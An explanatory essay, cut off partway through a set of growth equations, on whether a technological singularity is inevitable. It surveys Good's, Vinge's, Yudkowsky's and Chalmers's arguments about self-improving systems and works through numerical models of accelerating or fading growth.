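# Is a technological singularity inevitable? Self-improving systems and the routes to runaway growth

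## What is a technological singularity, and what is a self-improving system?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which improvements lead to further improvements and carry intelligence or technology far beyond the present human level in a short time. In the best-known version, people build a machine that designs machines better than they can, that machine designs a still better one, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Other versions start from biologically enhanced people, computer copies of human brains, or the growth of civilisation as a whole. Some writers think a singularity is possible, some think it is likely, and a few have called it unavoidable. The word also has several senses, which are easiest to separate by following its history.

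### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value grows without limit, as 1/x does near x = 0. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole. Stephen Hawking, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, said that the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future would break down" there. In discussions of technology, the word has kept both associations, runaway growth and the failure of prediction.

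The first known use of "singularity" to describe technological change comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and survives only in a second-hand account. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam paraphrased the remark in one sentence, without dating it or mentioning machines smarter than people. Just before it, he reported von Neumann's contrasting worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science.

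Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the word in its present sense. By his own account, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983, he wrote in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding. He was worried partly as a novelist, because a writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between to slow progress. Vinge explained that he and von Neumann both expected the future to become unknowable, but that his own reason was specifically that technology would produce something smarter than a human.

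*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, set out the idea at length. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the term to a mass audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The book rests on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technological progress as a whole speeds up exponentially, and predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

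### Three schools and three senses

The word "singularity" had come to cover so much that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, sorted its uses in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He found three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one that builds on it.

The accelerating-change school, which Yudkowsky associated with Kurzweil, holds that technology helps produce more technology, so change comes faster today than it did 500 years ago. Its strong form claims that technological change follows curves smooth enough to predict the dates of future inventions, including AI, fairly precisely. Vinge's event-horizon school argues that because human brains have produced all technology so far, a future shaped by something smarter will differ in kind. Its strong form claims that this future is wholly unpredictable, just as predicting the chess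 computer Deep Blue's moves would require playing at its level. The intelligence-explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that minds improving minds create a positive feedback loop. Its strong form adds that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process nears physical limits.

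The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, anyone who uses Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to predict the year 2099 has to assume that superhuman minds will neither make the future unpredictable nor speed up the trend. The claims also need different evidence. Decades of steady exponential progress in computing are good evidence for accelerating change, but much weaker evidence that a loop of minds improving minds would lead to runaway growth, because people were designing the chips the whole time.

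The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished a loose, a moderate and a strict sense of the term. In the loose sense, a singularity is any ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the moderate sense, it is an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, in which each generation of minds designs a more capable one. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers gives an example of how this could happen in theory. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every successor can do the same. The first design takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many generations fit into four years.

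Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule this out, but he thinks the argument still gives some reason to expect speed and intelligence to go far past the human level, perhaps up to the limits of physics. That would be enough for a singularity in the moderate sense. From here on, this report uses "technological singularity" in that sense, which does not require infinite growth, and extends it to include self-improving populations and economies as well as lines of designed minds.

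Whether a singularity has already begun depends heavily on what the term means. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), "We are past the event horizon". In July 2026 he said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Sanders (2026), however, reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that by December Altman was placing humanity on "the eve of the singularity", and notes that the term has no agreed measurable threshold. The payments company Stripe dated the beginning to 1 January 2026 but conceded, in a passage quoted by TechSpot (2026), that the word is "fuzzy".

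Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was more explicit in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), where he meant AI that drastically speeds up science and technology as a whole. This is close to Chalmers's loose sense. The moderate sense is stricter because it requires the loop to run largely on its own output. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the industry had not fully reached that point in August 2026 because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

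### What counts as self-improvement

Plenty of things get better without improving themselves. A good red wine may improve for ten years in a cellar, but it doesn't get any better at maturing. Wheat yields far more than it did a century ago, but that improvement came from plant breeders, and a high-yielding wheat plant contributes nothing to the breeding of the next variety.

Suppose a workshop uses its lathe to cut the parts for a more accurate lathe. The new lathe cuts better parts, which go into an even better lathe. The workshop is a self-improving system because its output increases its capacity to produce further improvements. Yudkowsky says this step "closes the loop".

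The definition does not specify how large each gain must be. The second lathe might be twice as accurate as the first, the third only a tenth better than the second, and the fourth barely better at all. The workshop would still be improving itself, but it would not be approaching a singularity.

Whether a system improves itself also depends on where one draws its boundary. A wheat plant does not improve itself, but wheat, farmers and breeders taken together might, because more grain feeds more people, some of whom become breeders. The same ambiguity arises with AI. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that today's language models cannot make themselves smarter. The numbers that determine a model's behaviour stay fixed once training ends, and a smarter model requires another training run, which people initiate. On this account,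 a model is like the wheat. Riemer and Peter grant, however, that models already generate training data and write some of the code around them. A whole laboratory, with its staff, chips and models, looks more like the workshop. Clark reports that Anthropic's researchers, working with AI, now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. That is a sign of a self-improving loop, but it does not show how strong the loop is, because more code is not the same as faster research.

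Chalmers points out that even a system far below human intelligence could set off the same sequence if it had the capacity to improve itself or to design something significantly more intelligent. He mentions a theoretical example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Evolution might count as an indirect example, since less intelligent animals gave rise to more intelligent ones through reproduction, variation and selection. But Chalmers doubts that many systems below the human level have this capacity in practice.

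### The proposed routes

Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. The last two items below are additions to his list.

- Artificial intelligence: people build computers with superhuman intelligence, and those computers design their successors.
- Computer networks: a large network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman intelligence.
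- Human-computer interfaces: the connection between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biological enhancement: scientists find ways to improve the natural human intellect, and the people they enhance find further ways.
- Civilisational growth: more people and more wealth pay for more research, which in turn supports more people and more wealth.
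- Brain emulation: engineers simulate a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, and then speed up, copy or modify the simulation.

Vinge thought networks and interfaces, which he grouped together as "intelligence amplification", were probably a much easier route to the singularity than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Of the intelligence amplification projects he listed, he thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring on the singularity before anything else did. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he added another possibility, the success of "fine-grained distributed systems", meaning large numbers of small computing devices spread through the physical world.

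He would probably have rejected civilisational growth as a route in its own right. He considered superhuman intelligence essential, and thought that without it fast progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. The broader definition used here includes civilisational growth, which is the route that best fits von Neumann's original remark.

The variety of routes made Vinge more confident, since if one failed, the others would remain open. This is reasonable up to a point, but the routes are not independent. Vinge said the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and brain emulation clearly does too, so a lasting stall in hardware would set back four of the six routes.

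### Four strengths of the claim

The weakest claim is that a singularity is possible. Chalmers's practical argument rests only on this claim. If there is even a small chance of a singularity, he argues, people would do well to think about what form it might take and whether they can influence it. Some critics deny that conventional computers could produce one. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that no computational machine can emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that Penrose still treats the brain as a physical mechanism, so engineers might build something that exploits the same physics.

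Others, most clearly Good, say that a singularity is likely. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was surer that an intelligence explosion would then follow, writing that it "unquestionably" would. No one built such a machine in that time, so his first prediction was wrong, but his prediction of an explosion remains untested.

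A third claim is that a singularity is certain unless something prevents it. Chalmers analyses this form of the argument, which concludes that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters". He uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster like nuclear war, a lack of interest, or active prevention by law or force. He doesn't count everything that could stop a singularity as a defeater, because the claim would then be nearly trivial. For example, if each gain in intelligence made the next one smaller, so that the process petered out, there would be no defeater and the claim would be false. Chalmers thinks there is a prima facie case for the claim, which is weaker than saying it is certain.

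Someone could accept this conditional claim in full and still think a singularity is unlikely. If they put the chance of a ruinous war or a permanent ban at 70%, for example, they would give a singularity only about a 30% chance.

The strongest claim is that a singularity is certain under any conditions. Vinge comes closest to making it. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and called its coming an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology. He argued that laws against it would only ensure that someone else got there first, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. But he claimed only that people will not hold back from a singularity if it is technically possible, and he took seriously the chance that it isn't. Some researchers at a 1992 workshop suspected that single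 neurons compute far more than most scientists believed, which would have left the hardware of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a human brain. In that case, Vinge wrote, "we might never see a Singularity". None of Good, Vinge or Chalmers makes an unconditional claim, which would also have to rule out technical failure and a catastrophe that ends research.

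## Why might any self-improving system lead to a singularity?

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued in three sentences that there would be an intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could build others better than itself. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

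Chalmers spells out a step that Good left implicit, and it is hard to fault. If a machine is better at design than any human, it can design something more intelligent than any machine humans can design. Humans designed this machine, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

Good's argument shows only that each machine can improve on itself by some amount. If the amounts shrink quickly enough, the machines can keep improving forever without becoming much more capable. Good also assumed that what the machines could do would happen. Even Yudkowsky (2013), who thinks Good was right, wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that "Many have since gone on to question Good's unquestionable."

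### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers restructured the argument so that anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which step they reject. He qualifies every premise with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it.

- Equivalence: within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- Extension: within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
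- Amplification: within decades of that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, a system of parts that obey physical laws, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He later gave the argument from evolution a secondary role, partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve on very few planets. We could not tell this from its appearance on Earth, because observers exist only on planets where intelligence has evolved.

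The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Almost every program ever written has had room for improvement, and he expects the same of learning algorithms. Chalmers points out that sexual reproduction is not extendible, because it reliably creates human-level intelligence but doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation is only a closer copy of the same mind. However, a large number of fast emulations might help researchers find an extendible method. Someone could reject the premise by arguing that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that the human ability to create intelligence happens to stop at exactly the human level. Chalmers finds neither very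 plausible, but he doesn't claim to rule them out.

The amplification premise restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. Suppose the first AI to surpass humans is more intelligent than its creator by some ratio δ, say 1.1. If each AI can create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least the same ratio, the series will eventually pass any fixed level of intelligence, including superintelligence.

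The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because each step must be at least as large as δ. That is correct, but it leaves open whether each system will be able to create a successor that much better than itself. Chalmers thinks it will because of the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. His argument only needs the thesis to hold within one class of systems that people can build, for as many generations as superintelligence requires.

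### How many generations?

Suppose superintelligence requires a hundredfold gain in capability and each generation is 10% more capable than the last. After n generations, capability has grown by a factor of 1.1ⁿ, which equals 100 when n = ln 100 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.3. The 49th generation is therefore the first to exceed a hundredfold gain.

The result depends heavily on the gain staying at 10%. Chalmers describes a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The table also includes a milder case, in which each gain is a twentieth smaller than the one before (10%, then 9.5%, then about 9%).

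| Gain per generation | After 10 generations | After 49 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 2.6 times | 107 times | None |
| Shrinks by a twentieth each time | 2.2 times | 6.0 times | 7.0 times |
| Halves each time | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |

The top two rows would be hard to tell apart for the first ten generations, but one leads to superintelligence and the other stops at about seven times the starting level.

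The numbers also depend on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. On a logarithmic scale, repeated 10% gains become equal additions, so each is a smaller percentage gain than the last. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that roughly match people's intuitive sense of intelligence. That is reasonable, but people have little intuition for what it would mean to be exactly 10% more intelligent than Einstein.

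How long the process takes depends on the length of each generation as well as the number of generations. At six months each, 49 generations take about 25 years. At 25 years each, roughly the length of a human generation, they take more than 1,200 years, which few people would call a singularity. To get his "soon after", Chalmers separately assumes that AI systems beyond the human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

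The economist Robin Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and culture develops as well. Hanson argued that these trends would carry intelligence arbitrarily far without AI. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years. That might take people past today's most intelligent humans, but the difference would be far smaller than the one between humans and mice. He saw little reason to expect cultural and economic growth to produce such a large difference within centuries either.

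### The argument without intelligence or computers

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing, especially across humans and machines. Chalmers therefore restates the argument using two capacities, G and H, instead of intelligence. G is a capacity that helps a system create other systems with more G, and H is whatever capacity people care about, such as the ability to do science.

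Let G(x) be the amount of the capacity that a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest G of any system that x is able to create. Chalmers calls G "self-amplifying", relative to us, if it meets two conditions:

1. We can create a system with more G than we have, so G′(us) is greater than G(us).
2. Among the systems that descend from us, raising G by some ratio raises G′ by at least the same ratio.

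Suppose the best system we can create, S, has 1.1 times our G. By condition 2, the best system S can create has at least 1.1 times the G of the best system we can create, which is S itself. So S can create a successor with at least 1.1 times its own G, the successor can do the same, and G grows without limit unless a defeater prevents it.

H will grow along with G if a large enough rise in G always produces a rise in H, even if H rises much more slowly. If a hundredfold gain in H takes a thousandfold gain in G, the process needs 73 generations of 10% gains in G instead of 49. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a possible G and some specific kind of reasoning as a possible H. He finds it more plausible that the ability to do science would rise with G than that happiness would, though he adds that better designers might be better at creating happy systems if they chose to.

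This version of the argument doesn't mention computers, so G could be the skill of surgeons who enhance the brains of the next generation of surgeons, or the research capacity of a whole economy. Chalmers considers enhanced brains, which might discover further enhancements that ordinary people could not. He suspects that the speed and structure of biological tissue would make such brains at best the first stage of an explosion. The argument has the same form in every case, which is the best reason to think it might apply to any self-improving system.

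The same generality makes the argument easy to parody. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience told Chalmers that the same reasoning might apply to teaching people. Chalmers then rewrote Good's argument, replacing the ultraintelligent machine with a "superteacher", someone trained to surpass every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, the parody goes, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers took the parody seriously, noting that ordinary teacher training might never produce a superteacher, which would break condition 1. He also doubted condition 2, because the pupils of a teacher who is 10% better do not necessarily become 10% better teachers, and the limits of the human brain may force the gains to shrink. A defender of Good can reply that designing AI differs from teaching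 in these respects, but since the two arguments have the same form, that reply needs its own evidence about AI and teaching.

### Starting below the human level

Good's machine had to surpass people at everything before an intelligence explosion could begin. Chalmers allows that a much less intelligent system could start one, but doubts that many such systems exist. He calls humans the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence, through the AI they might create. When Schmidhuber claimed that Gödel machines were well on the way to an intelligence explosion, Chalmers replied that he was hesitant because of the gap between the theory and any working implementation.

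Yudkowsky also thinks Good required more than is necessary. Natural selection has no foresight and can't write a computer science paper, yet it produced human beings. It did so by brute force, trying between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms by one rough estimate. He thinks a system could search more cleverly than evolution and try more designs than human engineers do.

He also described how the idea could fail. An optimizing compiler is a program that translates other programs into a faster form. Programmers can run one on its own code to make it faster, but running it on itself again achieves little, because the compiler is no better at finding improvements than it was before. A system well below the human level might get stuck in the same way, just as mice would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice. People would then have to keep improving the system by hand until it was about as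 good at computer science as they were. In 2013, Yudkowsky guessed that an explosion would take much more than a better compiler but significantly less than a sped-up John von Neumann, though he based this mostly on ignorance.

### Is the proportionality thesis true?

Chalmers thinks the success of his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he expressed "mild disappointment" that none of the 26 published commentaries on his paper focused on it. In his own short defence of the thesis, he expects a 10% gain in abilities related to intelligence to produce all sorts of breakthroughs, making the next gain well over 10%. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, with an average person. He says the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

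The philosopher David Thorstad examines the thesis in detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) and makes two objections to the Turing example. First, it is a single point on a curve. It might show that returns were high in the early days of computing, but sceptics can accept this, since they deny that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. Second, Turing's day was an unusually favourable time for high returns, because the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Thorstad also gives other reasons to expect returns to fall, including bottlenecks and physical limits.

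His other objection is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. If so, the example can't show that more intelligence brings proportionately more design ability. Chalmers could restate the example in terms of design ability alone, as his own G and H version allows. Thorstad argues that this fails too, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, and the difference between Turing and an average person no longer looks small, since Turing's achievements are good evidence that he was a far better designer.

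Both objections seem right to me as criticisms of the evidence, but they leave the thesis itself open.

Chalmers adds that even if intelligence stops rising, speed may continue to increase. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks such a being would surpass humans at least as much as humans surpass dogs, though perhaps not as much as humans surpass mice.

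### Evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky looked for evidence over a longer period. Evolution improved the brains of human ancestors for millions of years, so the fossil record may show whether further improvement got harder as the brains got better. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took about 1.8 million years, compared with 3.2 million for the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If improvement had become much harder, the later step should have taken far longer than the earlier one.

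Yudkowsky concedes that those species are somewhat arbitrary markers, so he adds evidence from brain size. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. As brains became more efficient, they could have shrunk and used less energy while keeping the same abilities. They grew instead, which suggests that extra thinking was still worth the energy. The fourfold increase is also modest, which counts against the view that every steady gain in intelligence requires an exponential increase in computing power.

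Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence probably became more intense, which could have kept gains steady even as returns fell, but he argues from population genetics that this can't hide a steep fall. A mutation with a fitness advantage of s has a chance of only about 2s of spreading through a whole population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, that means a 6% chance and 875 generations. If later improvements had brought much smaller advantages, most would have died out. He allows that sexual selection may be an exception, because it may have given slightly cleverer individuals far more offspring than their intelligence would otherwise have brought them.

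None of this was self-improvement in the relevant sense, because *Homo erectus* did not redesign its own brain. Yudkowsky argues that fairly steady pressure from outside produced fairly steady gains. In a system that improves itself, each gain makes the system better at improving itself, so the gains should accelerate. He expects most such systems either to get stuck early or to grow rapidly, with few in between.

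Hanson draws a different lesson from human history. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, interview notes from the research group AI Impacts, he says the literature on human uniqueness traces language and cultural evolution to several modest brain improvements, with no clear difference in architecture between human and other primate brains. On this reading, much of the human lead over chimpanzees comes from the ability to accumulate knowledge across generations, which a species gains only once. He adds that evidence of important architectural differences would influence his view.

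Yudkowsky had considered this possibility and replied that humans may have only just crossed the threshold, since they still can't copy a complete skill from one brain to another, as AI systems might be able to do. The printing press also came long after speech and writing, yet seems to have brought enormous gains. But he acknowledged that going from no accumulation to a little could matter more than going from a little to a lot.

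Hanson also argues that when people use tools to improve other tools, the burst of mutual improvement usually runs out quickly (2008 blog posts, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). By his count, no more than three such bursts in all of history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His main example of a burst that ran out is Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the tools had not made his team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thinks most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

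Yudkowsky and Hanson are closer on the size of the change than this suggests. As Yudkowsky describes Hanson's forecast, AI would gradually speed up the whole economy until its doubling time fell to between a month and a year. That could easily count as a singularity in the broad sense, even if no single machine far outpaced the rest.

The fossil evidence makes it less likely that returns fell steeply before the human level. It doesn't cover anything beyond that level, so Thorstad's complaint about sampling one part of the curve still partly holds. The evidence also concerns how hard it was for a blind process to improve brains, whereas the proportionality thesis is about how much a more intelligent designer gains. Yudkowsky connects the two by arguing that engineers should find the work easier than evolution did. For example, evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of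 times because half a wheel is little use to an animal, but an engineer can imagine the whole wheel in advance. This is a reason to expect engineers to get further, but it doesn't establish that their gains will stay in proportion.

### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers sums up his argument as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", and he sorts the possible obstacles accordingly.

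Structural obstacles prevent a capacity from amplifying itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or their efforts to do so might bring diminishing returns. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these obstacles. He is less worried that successive systems might get stuck at a design that no small change improves, because designers can also jump to a very different design that looks promising.

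A correlation obstacle arises if G explodes but the capacities people care about don't grow with it. For example, programs might become extremely good at writing programs without getting better at science or at making peace.

Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. They include disasters and shortages of resources, and Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of a resource such as energy. He thinks active prevention and a lack of will are the most likely to stop a singularity. Thorstad would place the main difficulty earlier in the argument, in its assumptions about growth.

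### Which word fails?

The word "any" is the weakest part of the claim that any self-improving system will lead to a singularity, because a system can count as self-improving however small its gains are. The workshop whose lathes improve by less each time is an example. Chalmers's argument requires the gains to stay in proportion, which is a much stronger condition.

Reserving "self-improving" for systems that meet Chalmers's condition would make the claim that any self-improving system leads to a singularity close to a theorem, but it would no longer be obvious that any real system was self-improving. "Lead to" would also need qualifying, since a defeater could still intervene, and a line of systems with a long generation time could take a thousand years to make much progress. Under either definition, showing that a particular route ends in a singularity requires evidence about how quickly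 its gains shrink, if they shrink at all, which the form of the argument can't provide.

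## When does self-improvement accelerate, and when does it fade?

In Chalmers's series of halving gains (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), capability never rises by more than about 21% in total. The first three generations add roughly 18 of those points, and the infinitely many later generations together add about three.

Whether a system's improvement fades like this or runs away depends on how the speed of improvement changes as the system becomes more capable. Most mathematical models express that relationship in one equation, and much of the disagreement about runaway growth is about one number in it.

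### The growth equation

The equation is:

dA/dt = k × A^m

Here A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, k is a constant that sets the pace, and m is the growth exponent. A might stand for intelligence, the number of researchers or the output of an economy. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found much the same relationship in models of knowledge, population, computing and cities.

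If m is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of growth, so the percentage rate stays the same. This is exponential growth, like money earning a fixed rate of interest. If m is 2, doubling capability makes growth four times as fast, so the percentage rate doubles. If m is ½, doubling capability makes growth only 1.4 times as fast, so the percentage rate falls by almost a third.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − m) times as long as the one before. The table shows five systems that all start at A = 1 and initially grow 10% a year.

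| m | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time to a hundredfold gain | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 990 years | None |
| ½ | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 180 years | None |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 46 years | None |
| 1.1 | 6.7 years | 6.2 years | 5.8 years | 37 years | Year 100 |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 9.9 years | Year 10 |

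In the bottom row, the doublings take 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 years, so capability passes every finite level before year 10. The exact solution is A = 1/(1 − t/10), where t is in years. This is hyperbolic growth, and year 10 is its finite-time singularity.

For any m above 1, a system that starts at A = 1 blows up at time 1/(k(m − 1)). With k = 0.1 and m = 1.1, that gives 1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 100 years. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses a general version of this formula as an upper bound on the blow-up time, because a system that always grows at least as fast as the equation requires must blow up by then. If m is 1 or less and k stays bounded, the system does not blow up.

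When m is below 1, growth slows in percentage terms but never stops. The system with m = ½ still reaches a hundredfold gain after 180 years and will eventually pass any level, whereas Chalmers's fading series never gets beyond 21%. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that diminishing returns can't stop growth completely in this equation, but that this is only a by-product of its simple form. More flexible equations can easily level off.

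Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg compares singularities in growth models with those in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which mark the limits of where the theories apply. Some economists have nevertheless rejected the equation because it produces an infinity. A 2007 paper that Sandberg quotes ruled out m above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. It also ruled out m below 1, because knowledge would then have started from nothing at a definite date in the past, which left only m = 1. Sandberg replies that a simplified model can be accurate for a while without holding for all time. This seems right. Exponential growth can't continue forever in a finite world either, but biologists still use it to describe bacteria in a fresh dish.

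### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones supplied a way to connect m to how research works. Earlier growth models implied that a larger research effort should bring faster growth, which, as Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued, did not fit the record of industrialised economies. In the notation that Ord uses, Jones's research equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

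A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The other two symbols describe two ways in which research gets less productive:

- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, measures crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's results and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers produce only 1.7 times as much.
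- β (beta), which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology takes 1.4 times as much research as the last.

With a fixed number of researchers, m is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so progress slows. In Jones's model, technology can keep growing exponentially only if the research workforce grows too. If the number of researchers rises by 2% a year, technology settles at a growth rate of 2% × λ/β. Jones therefore concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth, which economists usually take as given.

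Now suppose the researchers are themselves a product of the research. Ord, following recent models of automated AI research, lets A stand for the efficiency of AI software. If C is the amount of computing power, the number of AI researchers it can run is C × A. Putting that in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with m = 1 + λ − β. Closing the loop adds λ to the exponent. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

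The condition compares how much each doubling of efficiency increases research output with how much more research the next doubling requires. If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, who together produce 1.74 times as much research. The next doubling requires 1.41 times as much research as the last, so it takes 81% as long. If the first doubling takes a year, all the later ones together take a little over four more years. If the two values are swapped, each doubling yields 1.41 times as much research, but the next requires 1.74 times as much. Each doubling then takes 23% longer than the one before, even though AI researchers do all the work.

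The ratio r is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. (If λ is below 1, this is exact only while research effort grows exponentially.) This definition makes r easier to estimate than m, because one can compare past progress with the research that went into it. A later section covers estimates for AI software.

In his paper, Ord uses r where this section uses the exponent m. The two are related by m − 1 = β(r − 1), so they pass 1 together but otherwise generally differ. In the first example above, r is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and m is 1.3.

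All of this applies to human researchers too. If better technology feeds more people, and some of those people do research, then population growth becomes part of the loop, as it does in several models of human history. Sandberg describes a model with a fixed population in which research uses both existing technology and equipment bought with savings. Growth in that model can blow up even if neither technology nor capital alone could cause this. Jones later listed the possibility that AI "could augment or even replace people as researchers" among the forces that might offset a coming slowdown in economic growth.

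Good's intelligence explosion involves growth in intelligence itself, which this derivation does not model. In the equation, A is the number of researchers of a given quality that the computers can run, and those researchers don't get smarter. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a "labour explosion". He thinks it gives something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also choose to work on intelligence whenever that was more productive.

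### Speed explosions

Faster thinking can also produce more research from minds of the same quality. In Chalmers's four-year example, the first design took two years, and each generation of designers was twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last. If only the speed doubled, infinitely many generations would still fit into four years.

Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and stresses that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion. After ten doublings, the designers would work 1,024 times as fast but would be no more intelligent. Conversely, a line of minds could become more intelligent without speeding up. At two years per generation, the 49 generations of 10% gains needed for a hundredfold increase would then take 98 years, instead of less than four years with the speed doublings.

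Both Chalmers and Ord trace the idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, although the model in his paper is slightly different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a growing number of artificial researchers instead of a fixed number who think faster. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with today's human community as 1. Let x be the amount of computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be annual spending on AI researchers. His two equations are:

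dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

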